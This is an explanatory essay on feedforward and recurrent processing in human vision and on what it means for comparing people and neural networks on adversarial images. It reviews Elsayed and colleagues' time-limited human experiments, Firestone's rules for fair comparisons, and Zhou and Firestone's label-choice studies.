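# Feedforward and recurrent processing in human vision, and what they mean for comparing people and neural networks on adversarial images

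## How the brain processes an image and how an image is attacked

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered so that a neural network misclassifies it. These networks are computer programs that learned to name the contents of photographs from a very large number of labelled examples. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the best-known case, in which a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change to the pixels too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. People still see a panda in the altered picture.

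Researchers disagree about why people do so much better than networks on adversarial images. Brains and networks both analyse a picture in a series of stages, and their activity is similar in several respects. But the brain keeps processing the picture after the signals have passed through all the stages once, and an ordinary network does not. This later processing may protect people, or people may never have faced a test as hard as the ones networks face.

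### From the eye to IT cortex

The retina turns light into electrical signals. These travel through a relay in the thalamus, deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. Signals used for object recognition then follow the ventral stream, a chain of areas running from V1 through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal (IT) cortex.

Neurons in V1 respond to short line segments at a particular angle. Neurons further along respond to more complicated shapes, and some in IT, at the far end, respond to whole objects or faces. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014) describes activity in IT as selective for an object's identity and tolerant of changes in its position, size, pose and background. So a cat on the left of a picture and the same cat, smaller, on the right should produce very different activity in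 V1 but similar activity in IT.

Signals reach V1 about 60 milliseconds (ms) after a picture appears. Tapia and Beck (2014), in *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking*, give a range of 55 to 70 ms, based on electrical recordings in people. The arrival time in IT depends on the species and the method. VanRullen (2008), in *The power of the feed-forward sweep*, puts it at about 100 ms or less in monkeys, and the corresponding signals on the human scalp at 150 ms or a little later. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports similar times from single neurons in patients, with median onsets of 139 ms and 151 ms in two regions of the temporal lobe. A first pass therefore takes roughly a tenth to a sixth of a second.

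Early visual areas are still processing an image when later ones begin. *Characterizing Spatiotemporal Population Receptive Fields in Human Visual Cortex with fMRI* estimates that the response in humans peaks at roughly 50 to 110 ms in V1, 50 to 120 ms in V2, 70 to 170 ms in V4 and 80 to 200 ms in a later ventral area. These are peak times, so the responses begin earlier. The ranges follow the expected order but overlap heavily.

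The main argument for calling the first pass "feedforward", even though so much goes on at once, is about time. VanRullen calculates that up to ten synapses lie between the retina and the high-level neurons of the temporal lobe, so if those neurons fire at around 100 ms, each step can take no more than 10 to 20 ms. In that time most neurons can fire one spike and a few can fire two, which leaves very little time for areas to exchange signals before the first answer is ready. He also simulated a four-layer network in which every neuron fired at most once, and it could detect faces in natural photographs. This shows that one pass can support a crude kind of recognition, but not that human recognition normally stops after one pass.

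### Lateral and feedback connections

The ventral stream also carries signals in other directions. Lateral connections link neurons within one area, so the area's activity influences its own activity a moment later. Feedback connections run from higher areas back to lower ones, for instance from V4 to V1. Recurrent processing is processing that uses either type of connection. *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* (Lamme and Roelfsema, 2000) gives the classic account of how it differs from feedforward processing. It describes a fast sweep that carries the picture to many areas, after which lateral and feedback signals change what the neurons in those areas respond to.

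Estimates of the amount of feedback differ. In *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*, Wyatte, Jilk and O'Reilly (2014) say that feedback connections are nearly as dense as feedforward ones, while Elsayed and colleagues cite an estimate that there are many times more feedback connections than feedforward ones. By either estimate, a diagram of the pathway with only feedforward arrows leaves out about half of the connections or more.

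Recurrent processing begins early, because each area passes signals down as well as up as soon as it responds. Wyatte and colleagues cite evidence that feedback can affect the next lower area as little as 10 ms after the first response. In most reports, feedback reaches V1 at around 100 ms. Signals from the frontal and parietal areas that direct attention come later, at 150 ms at the earliest and more often between 200 and 300 ms.

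Some researchers therefore treat 100 ms as the dividing line, with feedforward activity before it and feedback after it. Tapia and Beck accept this only as an approximation, because lateral processing within an area can start sooner and a picture's contrast and fineness of detail shift all the arrival times. More recent human data fit the approximation fairly well. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) found effects they attribute to recurrent processing from about 100 ms in the early visual areas, and around 175 and 300 ms in the lateral occipital cortex, a higher area that responds to objects. After the first sweep, feedforward and feedback activity overlap in place and time, and no recording separates them cleanly.

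Researchers are more certain that recurrent processing happens than they are about what it contributes. Wyatte and colleagues propose that it helps the brain recognize partly hidden objects. In their account, when only the wheels of a bicycle are visible, the first pass activates just some of the IT neurons that respond to bicycles. Feedback from these neurons excites neurons in earlier areas that respond to the hidden frame, handlebars and saddle. Those neurons then strengthen the response in IT until it resembles the response to a whole bicycle. If the brain can fill in missing evidence like this, it might also be able to override misleading evidence. That it can do so is a conjecture, and much of the dispute over adversarial images depends on whether it is true.

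### Why a standard classifier is feedforward

A standard image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers, one for the intensity of each colour at each pixel. A first layer of simple computing units transforms the grid and passes the result to a second layer, and so on to the last, which gives a probability for each possible class. Information moves only from input to output. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, point out that such a network produces its answer in a single pass with a fixed number of transformations, however hard the picture is.

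This makes the classifier look like a model of the brain's first 100 to 150 ms of visual processing. Recordings from the primate visual pathway support the likeness, because activity in a network's later layers partly predicts them. The likeness is the reason to expect a perturbation that misleads a network to have any effect on a person.

Engineers can also build recurrent networks, by adding lateral or feedback connections and letting the network run for several time steps before they read its answer. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte explain that a recurrent network that runs for a limited time can be "unrolled" into a feedforward network that computes the same thing. For example, a network of three areas that runs for three steps becomes a feedforward network of nine areas, in which many connections are exact copies of one another. The recurrent version needs less hardware because it reuses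 the same connections at every step, and it can run for more steps on a hard picture. So if a recurrent network resists attack better than a feedforward one, the reason may be the loops themselves or the extra steps of computation.

### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Take a photograph $X$ of a cat, and a network that assigns each class $y$ a probability $P(y \mid X)$. An attacker who wants the answer "dog" looks for an altered picture $X_{\text{adv}}$ that solves

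$$\min_{X_{\text{adv}}} \; -\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid X_{\text{adv}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert X_{\text{adv}} - X \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $y_{\text{target}}$ is "dog". The quantity to minimise falls as the network's probability for "dog" rises: it is about 4.6 when that probability is 1%, and about 0.1 when it is 90%. The condition on the right limits the change. The expression between the double bars is the largest change to any pixel (strictly, to any of its colour values), and epsilon (ε) is the most the attacker allows. The difference between the two pictures is the adversarial perturbation.

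Pixel intensities run from 0 to 255. With ε = 32, a pixel that starts at 120 may end anywhere from 88 to 152, and all pixels may change by up to 32 at once. Some papers rescale intensities to between 0 and 1 and give ε as a fraction, so 4/255 in those papers is the same as 4 here. Elsayed and colleagues write the condition with an equals sign, so at least one pixel always changes by the full ε.

To find the perturbation, the attacker uses the network's parameters, the numbers set during training, to calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the probability of "dog", and how steeply. The attacker changes all the pixels by a small step in the direction that raises this probability, recalculates, and repeats, keeping each pixel within ε of its starting value. Each pixel's change has little effect by itself, but the effects add up because a picture has tens of thousands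 of pixels and the changes are all chosen to raise the same probability.

This kind of attack is targeted because the attacker chose "dog" beforehand. An untargeted attack is easier because it accepts any wrong answer. This is also a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has full access to the system and can check each step against it. White-box attacks are usually the most effective.

Without such access, an attacker can compute a perturbation on one network and try it on another. This is called a transfer attack, and it often works, even between networks with different designs or different training pictures. It works better if the attacker computes the perturbation on several networks together. Elsayed and colleagues did this with large perturbations (ε of 32 or 40) and succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time against two networks they had not used in the computation. Nobody has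 the parameters of a human brain, so experimenters also use networks to compute the perturbations they show to people.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack a network while it is learning and train it on the attacked pictures with the correct labels. Small perturbations change the trained network's answers much less often than an ordinary network's. The protection is strongest against the type and size of perturbation used in training. It isn't complete, since one of the two networks in the transfer test just described had been adversarially trained.

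An attacker designs an adversarial image to cause a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues warn against two misunderstandings of this definition. The first is that the change must be invisible to people, who can in fact see it at ε = 32. The second is that people and networks must disagree about the image, which would make it impossible by definition for an adversarial image to fool people. To decide what counts as a mistake on a photograph, researchers usually treat the label a person gave the original picture as correct, as long as the perturbation is too small to have changed what the picture shows.

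### How experimenters test people

In a forced-choice task, the participant must pick one of the given options, even if none seems right. A common version has two buttons, say "cat" and "dog", and no button for "neither" or "not sure". This method can detect weak effects. Someone with no idea presses each button about half the time, so if "dog" gets 55% of the presses over a great many trials, something is making people favour it, whether or not they notice. But a press on "dog" does not establish that the person saw a dog. A standard classifier always faces a forced choice, because it must divide its probability among the classes on its list.

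Backward masking means showing a high-contrast pattern straight after a picture to disrupt further processing of it. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025), for example, the picture stayed on the screen for 50 ms and a scrambled pattern followed for 300 ms. The mask takes the same route through the brain as the picture but 50 ms later, so it doesn't catch up with the picture's first pass. Feedback about the picture, however, has to travel back down to V1. It arrives around 100 ms after the picture appears, and the mask arrives between about 105 and 120 ms. From then on, V1 is processing the mask while higher areas are still sending down signals about the picture, and this mismatch is supposed to interrupt recurrent processing. Researchers disagree about how completely a mask does this.

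### The gap and three explanations for it

In the usual comparison between people and networks, a network labels a photograph "cat", an attacker adds a perturbation, and the network then labels it "dog". A person who looks at the altered picture for as long as they like still sees a cat. The gap narrows somewhat under time pressure, since Elsayed and colleagues found that perturbations influence people who see the picture only briefly before a mask appears.

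The comparison is also awkward because unhurried human viewers are being tested while human labels determine the correct answer. If a perturbation made these viewers say "dog", the picture would normally count as a picture of a dog, so their answer would not be an error. Elsayed and colleagues concede that any attempt to fool people without a time limit will need a better way to decide what a picture shows.

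Researchers have offered three explanations of the gap. The first is that recurrent processing protects people by correcting errors from the first pass over the next few hundred milliseconds. The second is that a fair test would shrink the gap, because networks face white-box attacks and a forced choice after a single pass, while people face weaker attacks and can take as long as they want. The third is that people and networks categorize pictures differently, so they would still make different mistakes in a fair test.

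## First view: recurrent processing protects people

On the first view, a perturbation misleads the first pass of human vision much as it misleads a network, and recurrent processing then corrects the error. If so, people should make the specific mistakes the attacker intended for the networks when an experimenter cuts recurrent processing short. Those mistakes should disappear when the same people get more time. Elsayed and colleagues opened the dispute in 2018 with a careful test that supported the first prediction, but they had much less evidence on the second.

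They also explain why this matters to engineers. Before any program could recognise objects, the brain was proof that object recognition was possible. If the brain resists adversarial images, it is also proof that a defence is possible. If the images mislead the brain too, security researchers might do better to design systems that stay safe even when a component makes this kind of mistake.

### Building an attack that might reach people

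The researchers took their pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of the classes are too narrow for most people ("Chesapeake Bay retriever"), so they merged some into six familiar ones, in three pairs: cat and dog (the "pets" group), spider and snake ("hazard"), and broccoli and cabbage ("vegetables"). A network's probability for "dog" is the total of its probabilities for the breeds. The researchers also removed pictures whose overall colour made the class easy to guess. For example, nearly all the pets photographed on large green lawns were dogs.

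To help the perturbations transfer to people, they attacked ten networks at once. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, the preprint of the study, combine the ten answers with a geometric mean:

$$P_{\text{ens}}(y \mid X) \;\propto\; \Big( \prod_{k=1}^{10} P_k(y \mid X) \Big)^{1/10}$$

Here $P_k(y \mid X)$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $y$. A geometric mean stays low if even one network gives the target class a low probability. For example, if one network gives "dog" 90% and another gives it 1%, the ordinary average is about 45% but the geometric mean is under 10%. So the attack cannot do well by fooling only the easiest networks.

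The second measure was a simulated retina. People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, whereas a network receives every part of a picture equally sharp. A perturbation could therefore depend on detail near the picture's edge that no human eye would pick up. To prevent this, the researchers put a blurring step in front of each network. For each point in the picture they calculated its angle from the centre of gaze,

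$$\theta = \arctan\left( \frac{\text{distance from the centre of the picture}}{\text{distance from the eye to the screen}} \right)$$

and then used measurements of the macaque visual system to estimate the finest detail an eye can resolve at that angle. The step blurs away anything finer. With a picture about 15 cm wide and a viewer 61 cm away, the middle of each edge is about 7° from the centre. The attacker can calculate how a change to any pixel passes through the blur, so the attack concentrates on changes that survive it. The researchers trained five of the ten networks with the blur already in place.

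They then changed each picture step by step:

$$X^{n} = \text{clip}_{[X-\epsilon,\; X+\epsilon]} \Big( X^{n-1} - 2\,\text{sign}\big( \nabla_X J \big) \Big), \qquad J = -\log P_{\text{ens}}(y_{\text{target}} \mid X)$$

Each step moves every pixel value by 2, and "clip" keeps it within ε of its starting value. With ε = 32, about an eighth of the full intensity scale, a pixel takes at least 16 steps to reach the limit. The researchers wanted a perturbation large enough that it might affect people, but small enough that a person with unlimited time would still give the picture its original label.

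Finally, they kept only the attacked pictures that misled all ten networks, so the attack's 100% success rate on those ten is a result of selection. Only its success rate on the two networks they held back tests whether the attack transfers.

### The trial

Each of the 38 participants sat in a dimly lit room and looked at a cross in the middle of a screen for half a second to a second. A picture then appeared for 63 ms, or 71 ms in some sessions. Ten random high-contrast patterns followed as masks, each lasting 20 ms. The participant pressed one of two buttons, labelled for example "cat" and "dog", at any time from the picture's appearance until 2.2 seconds after the last mask (2.5 seconds in some sessions). Participants therefore had much longer to answer than to look at the picture. Each session covered one pair of classes, and each person completed between 140 and 950 trials.

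Elsayed and colleagues used such short exposures to limit recurrent processing and to make weak influences on people's vision easier to detect. People who can look for as long as they like identify nearly every ordinary cat and dog correctly, so a weak influence might never produce a wrong answer. After a very short exposure, people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a weak influence toward one answer shows up in the error rate.

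A reviewer of Elsayed and colleagues' paper asked whether people made some errors by accidentally pressing the wrong button, since the button for each class changed at random between sessions. The published version describes practice trials with long exposures and feedback, which the preprint does not mention. Accidental presses should be equally common for every type of picture, so they cannot explain a difference between types.

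### Four types of picture

The participants saw clean photographs, which give a baseline error rate, and attacked photographs, in which a perturbation pushed the networks from the true class to the other class in the pair. More errors on the attacked photographs would not prove much by themselves, because any visible pattern laid over a photograph could make it harder to recognise.

The third type was a control for this, in which the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. A flipped perturbation has the same strength and mixture of coarse and fine detail, but it no longer lines up with the cat's ears or the spider's legs. If people do worse on attacked pictures than on those with a flipped perturbation, how the perturbation fits the picture must matter.

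Another possibility is that a perturbation aligned with a cat's outline simply makes the cat harder to see. People would then guess more often, and with only two buttons, half of their guesses would be "dog". These errors would look like a push towards "dog" even though the picture had only become less clear.

The researchers ruled this out with a fourth condition, called "false". They took a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, and perturbed it towards either "cat" or "dog", with ε raised to 40. Participants could still answer only "cat" or "dog", so every answer was wrong. If perturbations only destroyed information, people's choices would be unrelated to the target class, and they would pick it half the time.

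### The perturbations pushed people towards the target

People chose the target class significantly more than half the time in all three groups. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. Elsayed and colleagues plot these rates as bars without giving the numbers, but they report that the difference between the groups is also significant (p < 0.05). This is the best evidence for the first prediction, because perturbations generated from networks shifted people's choices toward the class that the attacker had chosen for the networks.

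When the right answer was available, people were also significantly less accurate, on average, on attacked pictures than on clean ones. They were less accurate on attacked pictures than on flipped ones too. That difference was clear for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and marginal for the hazard group (p = 0.05).

The slides of a talk on the study, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), show the attack's success against the two held-out networks separately for each group. The preprint gives the number of participants who did worse on attacked pictures.

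| | Pets | Hazard | Vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success on an ordinary held-out network | 87% | 85% | 57% |
| Attack success on an adversarially trained held-out network | 89% | 87% | 74% |
| People less accurate on attacked than on clean pictures | 29 of 35 | 19 of 24 | 21 of 32 |
| People less accurate on attacked than on flipped pictures | 22 of 35 | 16 of 24 | 23 of 32 |

(Most people took part in more than one group, so the totals add up to more than 38.)

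The bottom row gives weaker evidence than the p-values. If flipping the perturbation made no difference, each person would be equally likely to do worse on either type of picture. Chance alone would then give 22 or more out of 35 about 9% of the time, 16 or more out of 24 about 8% of the time, and 23 or more out of 32 about 1% of the time. Counting people this way ignores how much worse each person did, and it can miss an effect that thousands of trials reveal. But the p-values come from averages over all trials, which give more weight to the people who completed the most, and some completed nearly seven times as many as others. The "false" condition provides stronger evidence.

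Another reviewer of Elsayed and colleagues' paper objected that cats and dogs look alike in a brief glimpse, which could explain the bias. The controls mostly rule this out. Cats look just as much like dogs in the flipped pictures, but people made fewer errors on those. In the "false" condition, half the perturbations targeted each class, so a general habit of answering "dog" would cancel out. The bias was also strongest for spiders and snakes, which don't look much alike. The reviewer is right about the study's limited scope, though. Participants chose only between two classes from the same broad category, and nothing in the study suggests that a perturbation could make someone mistake a cat for a lorry.

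### Faster answers showed more bias

The researchers also measured how quickly people answered, and in the "false" condition they split each group's answers into fast, middle and slow thirds. The push towards the target was significant in the fast third but not in the slow third.

This fits the first view. If recurrent processing corrects errors over a few hundred milliseconds, the perturbation should affect people who answer early more than people who wait. Elsayed and colleagues instead suggest that people answered quickly when they felt confident, and felt confident when the perturbation had worked well. Many slow answers may also have come from people who had seen almost nothing and eventually guessed, which would bring the rate back to 50% without any correction. The researchers didn't control when people answered, so the result can't distinguish between these explanations.

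Comparing the three groups adds little evidence. People answered fastest in the hazard group, where the bias toward the target was strongest, and slowest in the vegetables group, where it was weakest. The paper reports a correlation of −1 between response time and the rate of target choices, but this is based on only three points.

When the right answer was available, the pattern reversed, and people took longer on attacked pictures than on clean or flipped ones, though only two of the comparisons were significant. The researchers suggest that features of the true class and the target class were competing. A cat perturbed towards "dog" still has a cat's whiskers, which could slow the answer, whereas an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" has no cat-like features.

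### People still did much better than the networks

The perturbations influenced people but affected the networks far more. The two held-out networks got 96% to 100% of the clean pictures right and only 6% to 17% of the attacked ones. Adversarial training gave no visible protection against perturbations of this size. In the slides, Elsayed and colleagues say people are "much more robust" than networks even when time is limited.

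The comparison is not exact, since the attack's success rate and the network's accuracy don't always add up to 100%. On vegetables, for example, the ordinary held-out network chose the target for 57% of the attacked pictures and the true class for 13%. It presumably gave the other 30% some other ImageNet label, which people could not do because they had only two buttons.

Even so, the difference is a problem for the simplest version of the first view. If the first pass of human vision worked like a network and recurrent processing supplied all the protection, a brief, masked exposure should have reduced people to roughly the networks' level. A defender could reply that the masks may have left some recurrent processing intact, or that the first pass may differ enough from a network that perturbations transfer to it less well than they do from one network to another. A defender who gives the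 second reply accepts that something other than recurrence also protects people.

The study doesn't establish which features of the pictures misled people. Elsayed and colleagues looked through the attacked pictures informally and noticed that the perturbations broke up the edges of objects, strengthened or created other edges, changed textures, and altered dark areas, where a small change in intensity is easier to see. Neurons early in the ventral stream respond to edges, so such changes plausibly mislead the first pass. A later check against the animal's overall shape might then correct the error, but the researchers did not test for one.

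### Two explanations for what happens with more time

Elsayed and colleagues report that their adversarial images mislead people who see them briefly, but generally not people who have unlimited time. They infer from this that lateral and feedback connections are involved in human robustness, and they offer two explanations.

The first view is that people with enough time are fundamentally more robust than neural networks because of their lateral and feedback connections. If that is right, engineers may be able to build more robust networks by adding similar connections.

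The other possibility is that people with unlimited time remain highly vulnerable, but to perturbations that nobody has yet computed. All ten networks in the study were feedforward, so an attack built on them exploits the weaknesses of a single pass. Those may no longer be the relevant weaknesses once recurrent processing has changed the brain's response. Recurrence would then protect people from this particular attack only because the attack was not designed to work against it.

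The experiment fits both explanations equally well. Telling them apart would require attacking a system whose recurrent processing closely matches the brain's, then showing the resulting images to people with plenty of time to look. The images should fool people if the second explanation is right, but not if the first is. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how strong the attacks tested on people have been.

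An attack could lose its effect with longer viewing even if recurrent processing corrected nothing. A longer look allows more recurrent processing, but it also lets the eyes move, which a 63 ms exposure does not. The simulated retina assumed a viewer staring at the centre of the picture. When the eyes move, parts of the picture that the attack treated as blurred become sharp, and the perturbation no longer suits what the viewer sees.

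### How little evidence there was on long viewing

Both explanations assume that the perturbations stop working when people have time to look. The researchers did not test this in a controlled experiment and rely mainly on inspection. They write that the perturbations generally leave the class unchanged for a viewer with no time limit, and they invite readers to check the printed examples. Most readers will probably agree, but they already know what the pictures are meant to show.

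The paper reports numbers for only one picture, a spider perturbed towards "snake". In the timed experiment, one of the four people who saw the clean version called it a snake (25%), as did four of the six who saw the perturbed version (67%). The researchers then surveyed 13 people who could look at the perturbed picture for a long time. According to the slides, none of them called it a snake.

Four out of six against none out of 13 is a large difference, but the researchers presented this picture as one that people often misread in the timed task. A picture singled out for a high error rate in six people would probably show a lower rate in a new group, even under the same conditions. The survey also changed more than the viewing time. The preprint calls it an "email survey" (the published version says only "survey"), so the participants presumably looked at the picture on their own screens,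 without the laboratory's controlled lighting and viewing distance.

Elsayed and colleagues explain in the preprint that they had a statistical reason for using short exposures. When people are nearly always right, a small change in their performance may not show up in their accuracy. If so, a lack of errors with long viewing doesn't prove that a perturbation has no influence. It might make a cat look slightly more like a dog without making anyone press the wrong button. Detecting this takes a more sensitive question than "cat or dog?", and a follow-up study in 2023 used one.

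The preprint and the published paper have the same design, main results and two explanations, but differ in emphasis. The preprint's title refers to "human" vision, and its abstract includes the claim that these are the first adversarial examples designed to fool humans. The published title specifies "time-limited humans", and the abstract no longer includes the claim to be first.

The preprint also opens with a picture that the published paper leaves out of its main text. It shows a cat perturbed towards "dog", and according to its caption the effect is strong even with long viewing. The animal looks like a dog, although the cat's whiskers and the original outline of its head are still visible to anyone who searches for them. This is a single, unrepresentative case. The researchers chose the picture because the cat already looked rather like a dog, and they did not use it in the experiment.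 They note that typical pictures from the experiment did not fool people without a time limit.

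## Second view: unequal tests exaggerate the gap

On the second view, much of the gap between people and networks comes from how researchers compare them. Under the same conditions, the two might make more similar mistakes.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) bases the general argument on a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does in a particular test. English speakers may lose track of a long sentence full of nested clauses because their memory is limited, even though they know its grammar. If they fail to understand a sentence in Mandarin, it is because they don't know the language.

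Psychologists often need this distinction when they compare different kinds of mind. Babies stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they probably expect things to fall and drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands. A better test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because their vocal tract is unsuited to speech, so researchers raised one among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone wants researchers to take the same care with networks before they conclude that a strange answer reflects a different way of seeing.

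### Three rules for a fair comparison

Firestone's first rule is to limit machines the way humans are limited. His example is the simulated retina that Elsayed and colleagues put in front of their networks. Because the resulting perturbations influenced people too, he thinks some of the apparent difference came from the eye rather than from later processing. But the experiment can't establish how much the retina contributed, because every perturbation that people saw came from an attack that combined the retina with ten networks and a large ε.

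The second rule is to limit humans like machines, for instance by making people choose from a network's labels. Firestone also counts brief exposure as such a limit. He reasons that a feedforward network's answers may correspond better to fast, early vision than to slower, more flexible thought, and a short exposure makes people depend more on fast vision. He suggests that it might make them more likely to call a teapot with the surface of a golf ball a "golf ball", as the network does.

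Someone who holds the first view can object that if recurrent processing makes people robust, it is part of human competence, and a brief exposure removes the ability the researchers wanted to compare. The time limit is fair when testing whether the first pass of human vision shares a network's weaknesses, but not when testing whether human vision as a whole is more robust. The second view therefore also needs evidence from people who have time to look.

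The third rule is to give people and networks each a task that suits them, even if the tasks differ. In one experiment that Firestone describes, people and networks had to recognise objects from small patches of a photograph. People's accuracy collapsed once the patch shrank below a critical size, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually. The original researchers concluded that people depend on indivisible visual features and networks do not. But they had chosen the patches by testing people. When other researchers used patches chosen by testing networks, the networks' accuracy also collapsed.

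Firestone admits that people and networks must rely on different features if they need different patches, but he considers this a fairly minor difference. The difference is harder to call minor for adversarial images, because an attack exploits whichever features a system relies on. The rule also raises a problem for the usual experiments, in which people see perturbations that an attacker computed for networks.

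### A difference that survives a fair test

Firestone's rules can also count against networks. His example is a set of 2018 experiments that tested nine feedforward networks on very simple drawings of shapes. The networks easily learned to judge whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one version of this task, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million.

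He then checks whether an unfair test could explain the result:

- Human limits would not help the networks, since people did better with those limits, and the experimenters had ruled out sharpness of vision as an explanation.
- People and networks had the same two answers to choose from, "same" and "different".
- Nobody had designed the drawings to suit people in any obvious way, and ducklings, pigeons and insects can do similar tasks.

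Firestone concludes that these networks lacked an ability that people have. He accepts that some other test might still reveal the ability, but thinks few superficial explanations for the failure remain. The example answers the worry that a defender of the second view could always blame a network's failure on the test. It doesn't show whether adversarial images belong with the shapes or with the patches, and Firestone doesn't claim that unfair tests fully explain people's resistance to attack.

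### How the design of a test can favour either side

The philosopher Cameron Buckner blames some of these unfair comparisons on bias. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) calls this bias "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human ability. Psychologists who study animals have long worried about seeing human abilities in them that aren't there, and more recently about overlooking real abilities because they measure everything against humans. Buckner thinks AI researchers have applied very little of this scepticism to the human side of their comparisons.

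He applies the charge to four common criticisms of networks: that they need too much data, that adversarial examples fool them, that nobody can interpret them, and that they exploit loopholes in a reward instead of solving the problem. He aims to rebut these criticisms, and he says explicitly that doing so would not prove that networks work like human minds.

For adversarial images, the inflated picture is a person who has plenty of time, views the image in good conditions and always names it correctly. Several common design choices help people live up to it:

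- People can look for a long time and move their eyes, so the perturbation has to keep working as different parts of the picture come into focus. The network gets a single, fixed view. Extra time also lets people reason about what they see. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, point out that a person may dismiss a perturbation as a harmless flaw in the image.
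- People can describe a picture freely, for instance as "a cat with speckles all over it". A standard classifier has no way to report that a cat looks odd.
- Screens and eyes lose part of the perturbation. A screen can't display changes smaller than one intensity step, or the out-of-range pixel values that some attacks use. The eye then misses detail that is too fine or too faint. The network gets the exact numbers.
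- Human judgement of the clean picture defines the correct answer, so unhurried viewers can hardly be wrong. Buckner argues that a network's verdict on an adversarial example may in fact be correct.
- Researchers may select images because people are unaffected by them. Some treat an image as adversarial only if people would not give the network's answer. If they discard the images on which people and the network agree, the remaining images exaggerate the disagreement that the attack produces.

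A brief exposure can instead put people at a disadvantage. The network still receives the whole picture in focus, and no mask interrupts its calculation. A person who sees the picture for 63 ms gets only the middle of it in focus, and then has to remember what they saw through the masks until they press a button. A high human error rate under these conditions doesn't establish that human vision has the same weaknesses as a network. Elsayed and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing people's answers across different types of picture.

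The number of labels to choose from also affects how often people agree with the network. Someone guessing at random agrees half the time when there are two labels, but almost never when there are 1,000. A two-label test can therefore make people and networks look more alike than they are.

### People choosing from the network's labels

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, had people choose from labels like those available to a network. They ran eight experiments online with 1,800 people in total. Each picture stayed on the screen until the person answered, so nothing cut recurrent processing short. In seven of the experiments, they told people that a machine had named the pictures and asked them to guess its answer.

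Five experiments used "fooling images", which look like meaningless patterns to people. An algorithm evolves these images until a network confidently classifies them as a familiar object. For example, the network labels one golden blob "bagel". The other three experiments used handwritten digits, photographs with a small perturbation in one corner, and computer models of solid objects with a perturbed surface, such as an orange that a network labels "power drill".

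Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people, and how many pictures, showed above-chance agreement with the network. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, later used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the network on average. The table gives both measures.

| Pictures | What people chose between | People above chance | Pictures above chance | Average agreement | Agreement from guessing |
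|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fooling images | Network's label and a random label | 98% | 94% | 74% | 50% |
| Same 48 | Network's first and second choices | 91% | 71% | 62% | 50% |
| Same 48 | All 48 labels, to guess the machine's answer | 88% | 79% | 10% | 2% |
| Same 48 | All 48 labels, to answer "What is this?" | 90% | 81% | 10% | 2% |
| 8 fooling images resembling television static | The 8 pictures, to match a given label | 81% | 100% | 29% | 12.5% |
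| 100 perturbed digits | The nine digits other than the original | 89% | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 22 photographs with a perturbed corner | Network's label and a random label | 87% | 100% | 73% | 50% |
| 106 perturbed solid objects | Network's label and a random label | 83% | 78% | 60% | 50% |

In the first experiment, people might have preferred "bagel" to "pinwheel" for a golden blob just because bagels are golden. The second experiment therefore compared the network's first choice with its second, which for the blob was "pretzel", also golden and curved. People still tended to prefer the network's first choice. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can pick up on "deeper features" of the images. The fourth experiment left out the story about a machine and asked people what each picture was, which made almost no difference.

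Zhou and Firestone explain the agreement by pointing out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. People have separate concepts for these, but a network can only choose the label that fits best. When it labels the blob "bagel", this may be comparable to a person judging that the blob looks more like a bagel than a roof.

This is a good explanation for fooling images, which have no correct label, but it works less well for an ordinary photograph of a cat. "Cat" is on the network's list, so a shortage of labels can't explain why the network labels the photograph correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

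The experiments with perturbed digits, photographs and objects don't settle whether people were fooled, because people couldn't choose the original class. Someone who looks at a daisy with a perturbed corner and picks "jaguar" over "milk can" may have no doubt that it is a daisy. Their answer shows that the perturbation resembles a jaguar more than a milk can, but not that they mistook the daisy for a jaguar. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that people could find the gibbon in the well-known panda picture, even with a forced choice, because of the limits of eyes and screens.

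### How much agreement there was

Dujmović and colleagues objected that figures such as 88% and 90% make the agreement sound much stronger than it was. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. The probability that a guesser gets $k$ matches is

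$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k} \left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

This gives about 37% for exactly one match and 26% for two or more. Adding half of the 37% to the 26% gives about 45%, so nearly half of a group of blindfolded people would count as agreeing with the network. In the two experiments with 48 labels, the average person agreed with the network on just under five pictures, and none of the 335 people agreed with it on half of the pictures or more.

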